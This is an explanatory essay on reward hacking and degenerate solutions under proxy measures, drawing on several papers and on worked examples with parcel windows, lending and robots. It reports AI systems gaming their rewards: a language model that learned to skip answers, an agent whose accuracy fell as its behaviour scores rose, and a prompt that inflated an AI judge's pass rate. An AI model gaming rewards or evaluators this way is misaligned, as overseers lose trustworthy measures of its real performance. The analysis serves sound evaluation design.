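Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Such a change is almost always available. An exception is a homeowner who wants three rooms cleaned but rewards a robot only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, no change that raises its reward can reduce the number of clean rooms.

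Random choices remove this protection. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time earns 0.9 and leaves 1.9 rooms clean on average. If it skips the kitchen and always cleans the attic, it earns 1 and leaves one room clean. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a learner can randomise freely, every reward that distinguishes between policies is hackable unless it ranks them exactly as the true goal does. This holds even if we consider only policies that are close to the best.

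They add that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also notes that hackability does not show whether a learner's final policy is good or bad.

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) shows the difference between a failure that is available to a learner and one that its training favours. Sahoo and Shenk trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it for citations, legal terms and length but not for correct answers. They then gave it 320 yes-or-no legal questions.

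| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Right, as a share of answers | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Right, as a share of questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions | 40.0% | 3.7% |

Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is an optimal response to this reward. But if an answer doesn't affect the citations, legal terms or length, answering earns the same reward, so the proof shows mainly that the reward permits this failure. The length limit probably made the failure more likely. The model could write at most 256 tokens (pieces of words), but the reward kept rising beyond that length, so the model filled the space with other text and reached the limit before the answer at the end. They have not yet tested the model with a longer limit, which would show whether it had also learned to avoid answering.

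The trained model would meet a 5% limit on wrong answers per question, and its accuracy when it answers seems to have improved. But that improvement is based on about 35 answers, and accuracy when answering fell sharply in a smaller test. Only the answer rate and the share of all questions answered correctly reveal the failure.

A degenerate solution is available in all the cases below, but what favours it differs.

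| Case | Degenerate solution | What favours it | Figure that hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction sets | Full and empty sets in turn | Tuning the step size for the tightest bound | Coverage |
| Robot in a crowd | Standing still | Sets that become infinite after a miss | Distance from people |
| Filtered answers | Empty answers | Strict targets and poor confidence scores | Share of responses without a false claim |
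| Bypass surgery | Refusing the sickest patients | Public death rates | Deaths among patients who had surgery |
| Robotaxis | Driving only on safe roads | No evidence of a push in Waymo's data | Crash rate against a national average |
| Lending | Never lending to a good group again | Bad luck, then no new outcomes | Default rate |
| Recommenders | Losing or changing unusual users | Retraining on those who stay, or selecting for later accuracy | Prediction error |
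| Overloaded vans | Making every option bad | Seeking low external regret | External regret |

### Controllers and planners

A conformal controller cannot plan to reach a degenerate solution, because its update uses only the latest loss. It gradually becomes more cautious when bold decisions keep failing, and bolder again after safe rounds. It can also change its situation by accident, without comparing the possible outcomes. For example, if wide windows drive away city-centre customers, misses become rarer and the windows narrow again.

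A system that sees the later effects of its actions can make that comparison. In tests by Krueger and colleagues, adding an outer selection step was enough to make learners seek easier rounds. A long-run bound also lets a planner save up slack. If risky deliveries are profitable, the company has a reason to collect easy parcels first and use up the permitted misses on risky ones later.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* how training on an imperfect reward can first raise the true reward and then lower it. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space. Training moves the policy in the direction of the imperfect reward until it reaches a face, then slides it along that face. If the imperfect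 and true rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, the first stretch improves both. Sliding along a face can then lower the true reward.

In simulations covering 30,400 combinations of settings, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The effect was milder for agents that gave less weight to future rewards. A designer who knows the largest possible angle between the two rewards can calculate when to stop training. Stopping then prevented every fall, but gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. A loss target resembles early stopping because the pressure to reduce losses ends once the average reaches the target. But nobody calculates a 5% target from a known limit on the measure's error, so the target has no comparable guarantee.

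*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies much more capable agents that pursue a fixed, imperfect objective about outcomes. Under its conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, intermediate capability gives valuable results, and extreme competence leads to catastrophe. This result is about catastrophes, so it doesn't mean that simple learners are harmless. For example, the lender's simple rule of stopping after three defaults shut out people who would have repaid.

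### When a second measure becomes a target

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an AI system as dividing a fixed amount of effort among several qualities. The weight that guides its effort on each quality is

s × reward weight + (1 − s) × true value

Here s is how strongly the evaluation, rather than the designer's real goals, drives the system. A quality that nobody measures has a reward weight of zero.

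Suppose the parcel company values punctuality, narrow windows and service to the city centre at 1 each. It has 100 units of effort, s is 0.8, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The effort spent on each quality is then proportional to the square of its weight.

| What the company rewards | Effort on punctuality | Effort on narrow windows | Effort on the city centre | Total value |
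|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at their true value | 33% | 33% | 33% | 17.3 |
| Punctuality | 93% | 4% | 4% | 13.5 |
| Punctuality and narrow windows | 49% | 49% | 2% | 15.4 |
| The same, with narrow windows at four times their value | 8% | 92% | 0.3% | 13.0 |

The second measure helps overall when its weight is right, but the city centre gets even less effort than before. If the weight is too high, adding the measure does more harm than good. Wang and Huang also state that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever its reward weight is below its true value. This does not hold in general, because only relative weights matter. If punctuality were the only measured quality and its weight were 0.9, it would still get 91% of the effort.

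The model assumes that work on one quality takes effort away from the others. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the distortion is smaller when the same work improves several qualities, as better traffic forecasts would. They also argue that evaluation will fall behind as AI systems gain tools, because ten tools form 45 pairs that could interact badly and a hundred tools form 4,950.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a real case in which added measures became targets. Developers trained an agent on a weighted sum of correctness and four measures of good behaviour, including cost and redundancy. Around step 1,302, accuracy had started to fall while the behaviour scores were still rising. A weighted sum lets gains on easy measures offset losses on hard ones, much as a long-run average lets easy rounds offset hard ones. Requiring a minimum score on each measure would prevent this, but the agent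 could still neglect anything unmeasured.

A second measure is most useful when its errors differ from those of the first. For example, coverage adds nothing to a miss rate, because both ignore width. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible rewards, so exploiting a flaw in one is less likely to benefit the policy. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several measures of the same goal might reduce error, but leave the question open.

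Someone still has to check whether the result is better than what came before. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) includes this comparison in its definition of reward hacking, which occurs when optimising a measure that normally tracks the true goal leads to worse results on that goal than a reference policy achieves. In its traffic example, average speed stands in for commuting time, and the reference policy is ordinary human driving.

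### Failures and measures

The table below applies these ideas to the measures in earlier sections. The answer rate treats full sets, empty sets and stopping as refusals. The first three rows assume that the system can still see what happened after a refusal. Some entries depend on a condition:

- If priced: the loss includes a high enough charge for caution, refusals or lost customers.
- If grouped: the report gives the figure separately for groups that reflect difficulty.
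- Over all cases: the figure includes cases that the system refused or drove away.
- Over answers: the figure leaves out refusals.
- With an experiment: someone accepts some refused cases at random, or tries another policy on a similar population.

| Failure | Task benefit or set size | External regret | Policy regret | Answer rate | Group-conditional loss | Loss reweighted to a reference mix | Outcomes observed |
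|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant caution | detects | if priced | if priced | detects | misses | misses | misses |
| Alternating outputs | detects | if priced, on some data | if priced, on some data | detects | misses | misses | misses |
| Declined hard inputs | over all cases | if priced | if priced | detects | over answers | over answers | misses |
| Missing feedback | misses | with an experiment | with an experiment | if grouped | misses | misses | if grouped |
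| Changed situation mix | over all cases | misses | if priced, with an experiment | over all cases | if grouped | if grouped | if grouped |
| Spoiled alternatives | with an experiment | misses | with an experiment | misses | misses | misses | misses |

Group-conditional and reweighted losses don't detect constant caution, because whole-day windows never fail in any group. They can also fail to detect declined inputs. If refusals count as rounds with no loss, the company can cut the city-centre loss rate from 20% to 5% by declining three quarters of those parcels. Averaging only over the parcels it answers returns the rate to 20%, unless it declines every city-centre parcel and there is nothing to average.

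The alternating predictor's pinball regret is close to zero on some data, so that measure can miss the failure. Checking coverage within ordinary groups can miss it too, because the predictor can have 90% coverage in each group. Grouping rounds by the width of the window reveals the failure.

Missing feedback doesn't show up in a lender's profits, and the lender can't calculate its regret without lending to some applicants it would otherwise refuse. The number of observed outcomes helps only if the lender reports it for each group, since a large total would look reassuring even if some groups had few outcomes.

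When a company changes the mix of situations it faces, the choice of denominator can reverse the ranking. The company with the surcharge gives more correct two-hour windows per parcel received than the company that declines hard parcels. But per 1,000 original customers, it gives about 601 correct windows, compared with 675 for the other company, because about 367 of its customers have left. Group-conditional and reweighted losses still show the 20% miss rate in the city centre, as long as some of those customers remain and the records include what makes their deliveries hard.

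Spoiled alternatives are unusual among these cases because they raise the loss. A severe case therefore exceeds the bound, but a milder one can stay within it. If overloading the vans raises the miss rate from 1% to 4%, the company still meets its 5% target. It can see the 4% miss rate in its own records, but not that 1% was possible.

These entries all assume that nobody rewards the system, or the people who tune it, for the added measure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a revised prompt that raised the pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the vocabulary that an AI judge preferred, but did not change the system's precision in finding defects. Wahi recommends keeping some evidence of quality independent of the score that developers optimise. If the parcel company paid its managers for a high answer rate, they could replace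 every whole-day window with one from 8:00 to 19:59. The answer rate would rise to 100%, but the average width would fall by only a minute.
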